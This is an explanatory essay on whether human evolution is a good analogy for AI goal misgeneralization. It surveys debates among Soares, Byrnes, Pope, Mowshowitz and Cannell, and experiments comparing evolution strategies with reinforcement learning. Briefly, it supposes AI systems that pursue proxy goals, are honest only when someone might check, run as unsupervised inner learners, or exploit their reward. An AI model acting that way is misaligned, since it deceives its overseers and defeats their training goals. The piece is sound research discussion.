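People can now reason about genetic fitness, but this hasn't changed what they want. In a passage quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), Soares argues that apes couldn't reason about fitness, and that their human descendants didn't start eating or having sex for its sake once they could. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022) proposes a test. Suppose someone offered to kill you and use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. A person who valued fitness above everything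 else would gladly accept.

A single case, such as human evolution, is enough to show that a search can produce minds with goals other than the one it selected for. But the CoinRun agent and Friedl and colleagues' proof already show the same for trained systems. Human evolution adds something only if it also indicates how likely advanced AI is to depart from the goal it was trained for, or how far it would depart.

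### Genes that build a learning brain

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, disputes the premise that AI training resembles natural selection. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. Byrnes prefers a comparison in which training corresponds to what happens within one person's life:

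| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code that trains and runs the system |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

Natural selection does not appear in the table because engineers write the code. Byrnes argues that automated search suits programs that need little computing power but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so Byrnes expected people to keep designing them. The evidence has become less one-sided since 2021, because an automated search by Google DeepMind found a reinforcement learning rule that beat hand-designed ones on Atari games.

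Byrnes still expects giving an AI the intended goals to be very difficult under either comparison. The disagreement is about which precedent to study, and it depends partly on the unsettled question of how much lifetime learning shapes people. In an answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says evolution mostly shaped a learning algorithm, while researchers such as Steven Pinker give lifetime learning a smaller role. Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Pinker's view.

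Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the same distinction to dispute the premise about changed conditions. In goal misgeneralization, one system is trained and then encounters new conditions. But a person born today learns from birth in a world with sweeteners and contraception, rather than learning among prehistoric foragers and then moving to a modern city. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. Different behaviour from two runs on different data isn't evidence that either system misgeneralized.

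Inherited rewards, however, stayed much the same across those runs. Babies, for example, still inherit genes that make sugar taste good. If we treat these rewards as the system, the original argument fits, because natural selection tuned them in one environment and they now operate in another. If we treat the brain as the system and the rewards as its specification, a person who uses contraception gets what the specification rewards. That looks more like specification exploitation, and the lesson for AI would be to choose rewards carefully. We can't tell from the human case which comparison to use.

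### Does a different mechanism make the evidence worthless?

Pope's title refers to Soares's prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its good behaviour does not. Supporters of the prediction point to how quickly human civilization outpaced biological evolution, which Pope attributes to culture. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what a brain learns, it accumulates knowledge roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

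AI developers don't discard billions of learning steps after each adjustment, so Pope expects no similar jump. To repeat what happened in human evolution, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer search, and let it run unsupervised. Pope concludes that human evolution is no evidence about how far AI goals will depart from training.

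In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz objects to each of Pope's conditions. He argues that an inner learner would be just as dangerous if nobody had created it deliberately, and that it would only need to be better than the outer search at the relevant tasks, not billions of times stronger. He adds that supervision would help only if it were effective. Natural selection has never stopped acting on human culture, yet many cultures now have few children. Separate training runs don't reassure him either, because if people's values depend so heavily on the circumstances in which they learn, AI values may too, and developers keep changing how AI systems are trained.

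Mowshowitz also asks what we would have concluded if people had turned out to care mainly about their genetic fitness. We would surely have taken this as a hopeful sign for AI, so the opposite observation must count at least slightly against it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can be true even if Pope is right about the mechanism. Suppose we start out undecided, at 50%, about whether powerful searches usually produce minds with goals other than their specification. If they usually do, we would expect a 90% chance of seeing this in humans. If they usually don't, we might still expect a 60% chance, because of peculiarities of biological evolution such as the separate learning brain. Observing humans as they are then raises our estimate from 50% to

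0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If humans had cared mainly about fitness, the probability would have fallen to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. The differences Pope describes make the observation less informative by raising the second chance towards the first, but it is still evidence unless the two are equal.

Newer training methods may make AI training more like natural selection. A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether a language model that reasons at length before answering resembles Pope's unsupervised inner learner. Another replied that developers can train on the reasoning itself, whereas animals don't pass their experiences to their offspring through their genes. That difference disappears if developers reward only the final answer or if the reasoning stops being readable.

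### Would finer control produce better goals?

Gradient descent can store far more information in a model than natural selection could store in a genome. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. At two bytes each, the 405 billion parameters of the language model Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much. Natural selection could add only a handful of bits per generation, while gradient descent calculates an adjustment to every parameter from each batch of text.

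Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent is less likely than natural selection to produce real friendliness and honesty, which makes the outlook for AI worse. Our ancestors needed to seem friendly and honest, and a few genes could not encode a complete guide to when lying is beneficial. It was simpler for genes to produce people who really were friendly and honest. Gradient descent can encode a vast number of conversational patterns, so it does not depend as much on that simpler solution. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a suspicion rather than a measured result, and they warn against broad biological analogies, although they find narrow ones useful.

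The essay *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. It points out that developers choose an AI's training environments and rewards, much as breeders did for dogs. Dogs have become calmer around people than wolves are, and many breeds rarely attack unprompted. Gradient descent should allow even better control, since breeders have to wait for useful mutations. A language model can also learn what its developers want, whereas no dog's genome contains the idea of a good companion. The essay concedes that understanding a goal isn't the same as adopting it, and that a superintelligent dog might prefer to replace humanity with better owners.

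Both arguments leave out whether the training score can distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that seeks the corner scores as well as one that seeks cheese. Fine adjustment can't correct this, whether the mouse's brain has ten parameters or a trillion. The extra capacity also allows a more complicated proxy, such as being honest only when someone might check.

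Developers have an advantage over natural selection that comes more from engineered design than from gradient descent. Natural selection couldn't select against a liking for ice cream before ice cream existed, as Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, but developers can penalize unwanted behaviour in an AI. They can also invent situations that haven't occurred yet and train on them, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with an adversary that edited mazes. This is a good reason to expect AI training to do better than natural selection, but we can't infer from it how much better.

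### Was fitness ever the target?

Another objection is that natural selection had no target for people to miss. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that evolution has no goals, so the evolution argument has to treat fitness as if it were the score in a training run. In biology, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Suppose a moth breeder lets every light moth reproduce but only half of the dark ones. The light moths then have twice the fitness of the dark ones. The breeder's target is a light colour, and the twofold difference in fitness only describes how strictly the breeder selects.

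The traits that selection favours also change. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the trees, and light ones returned when the air became cleaner. On this view, selection favoured many separate human traits at different times, including sexual desire and care for children, and most people still have them. An AI trained on one constant objective might be even more likely to keep it, since no other objectives would compete with it.

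This objection is to the first premise, that selection applied one steady criterion from which people later departed. But a steady criterion can favour different behaviour at different times. A Go program that plays copies of itself is always trained to win, though a trick may work only until its opponents learn to block it. Each moth colour likewise spread when it hid moths from birds. The change in colour followed from what helped moths survive and reproduce, not from a choice like the breeder's.

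Even if fitness was never a target, a drive can outlast the circumstances that made it useful. The human case therefore still illustrates how a goal can stop producing the results it once did. But without a single target, we can't measure how far people have departed from it, so the case only weakly supports the prediction that an AI's goals will be unrecognizable.

### Have humans failed by evolution's measure?

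In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) accepts fitness as the measure but disputes that humans have done badly by it. Counting copies of human genes, Cannell finds our species more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. Cannell also argues that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier ones that had died out, but acknowledges that we could only be observing this from a world where our own species survived. Contraception is also not new, as people have used forms of condom for at least 5,000 years.

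Critics in the comments reply that selection within a species depends on a gene's share of the population, not its total number of copies. Suppose carriers of gene A leave 5% more offspring than they otherwise would, but A also harms the whole population as it spreads. If a fraction *p* of the population carries it, the average number of surviving offspring per parent, adjusted so that 1 keeps the population steady, is

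carriers: 1.05 − 0.2*p*

others: 1.00 − 0.2*p*

Carriers of gene A always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to everyone. The average is then 0.85, so the population falls to about 4% of its original size within 20 generations. Measured by relative share, gene A has succeeded completely. People who could raise more children but choose not to are failing by that measure, however large the human population is.

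Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans aren't a failure by any reasonable measure. Most biologists would give selection between species a much smaller role than selection within them. The critics also object to choosing the measure after seeing the outcome, since any search looks successful if we define its target as whatever it produced.

A still broader defence counts lasting existence as success, whether or not genes survive, and humanity might do very well by that standard. But survival is useful for almost any goal, so a long-lasting species needn't share the goal of whatever produced it. An AI that copied itself across the world would succeed by that standard even if its developers were horrified.

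Human population size is also weak evidence about human goals. Farming and medicine let people raise more children, and for most of history people's desires still led them to do so. A proxy goal behaves this way while it matches the intended one. Soares's offer is a better test because it separates fitness from nearly everything else people value. Still, Cannell's evidence shows that mismatched goals need not produce a bad outcome at once, or by every measure. A speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* expects the mismatch to grow, since industrial society gives parents more ways to help their children without increasing their genetic fitness.

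### Evolving and training the same network

Researchers have also compared evolutionary and gradient-based methods on the same networks. These comparisons use evolution strategies, the method behind the learned optimizer VeLO. The search makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to the parameters of each and scores them all. It then moves the original towards the better copies:

new *θ* = *θ* + *α* × average of (*z* × *ε*).

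Here *θ* is the list of parameters, *α* sets the step size, *ε* is the direction of a copy's noise, and *z* is that copy's score after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose there is one parameter and two copies, and noise of +1 gives a score of 6 while noise of −1 gives 2. The *z* values are 1 and −1, so the average of *z* × *ε* is 1 and the parameter rises by *α*.

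Evolution strategies resemble gradient descent, but Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) show in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that the two methods can optimize for different things. Evolution strategies maximize the average score of noisy copies of a network, rather than the score of the network itself. Suppose network P scores 10 but its noisy copies average 3, while network Q scores 8 and its copies average 7. Evolution strategies would favour Q, whereas a method that scores only the exact network would favour P.

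The researchers first showed this on landscapes with two parameters. One was shaped like a donut, with a high-scoring ring around a low-scoring hole. With enough noise, the search settled in the middle of the hole, because its copies landed on the ring. With very little noise, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as did finite differences, a method that estimates the local slope from tiny changes. On another landscape, the noisy search crossed a gap that blocked finite differences.

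They then trained networks with about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid walk, using evolution strategies, a genetic algorithm and a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. Among networks that walked about equally well, those trained with evolution strategies withstood random changes to their parameters much better than those from the other two methods. The genetic algorithm is also an evolutionary search, so the robustness came from averaging over noisy copies rather than from evolutionary search in general.

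*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that the two methods become equivalent as the number of parameters grows. This casts doubt on whether the differences between them seen with two parameters apply to large networks. It doesn't contradict the humanoid result, because that experiment did not include finite differences.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 noisy copies per step. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods. The table gives accuracy for four of the seven models, with the better of two GRPO versions.

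| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies did best on all seven models using the same settings each time, even though the researchers tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model. This is good evidence that evolution strategies can train large networks, although the method's own developers ran the tests and used only one arithmetic task.

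Qiu and colleagues also trained models to answer concisely. They report that reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added another penalty, while evolution strategies kept the models' behaviour reasonable without one. They suggest that a group of slightly varied networks is harder to push into an exploit than a single network. This is plausible for exploits that need precise parameters, because most of the varied copies would lose them. But many exploits still work after small changes to the parameters. For example, a slightly altered version of one of Sims's tall creatures would still fall over and score well. The two methods may also have changed the models by different amounts, so a fairer comparison would use models that had moved equally far from their starting points.

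These experiments provide little evidence about the human analogy, because evolution strategies change a network's parameters directly, without a genome that builds a learning brain. Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures are closer to the human case, since they inherited a way of evaluating their situation and learned their behaviour.

An agent can be robust to noise in its parameters without pursuing the intended goal in new surroundings. For example, a CoinRun agent could keep running right after thousands of small changes to its parameters and still miss a coin that has been moved. To compare the goals that the two methods produce, researchers could train CoinRun agents with each method until they earned equal rewards, then move the coin. Evolution strategies might do worse, since running right may be more robust to noise than finding the coin.
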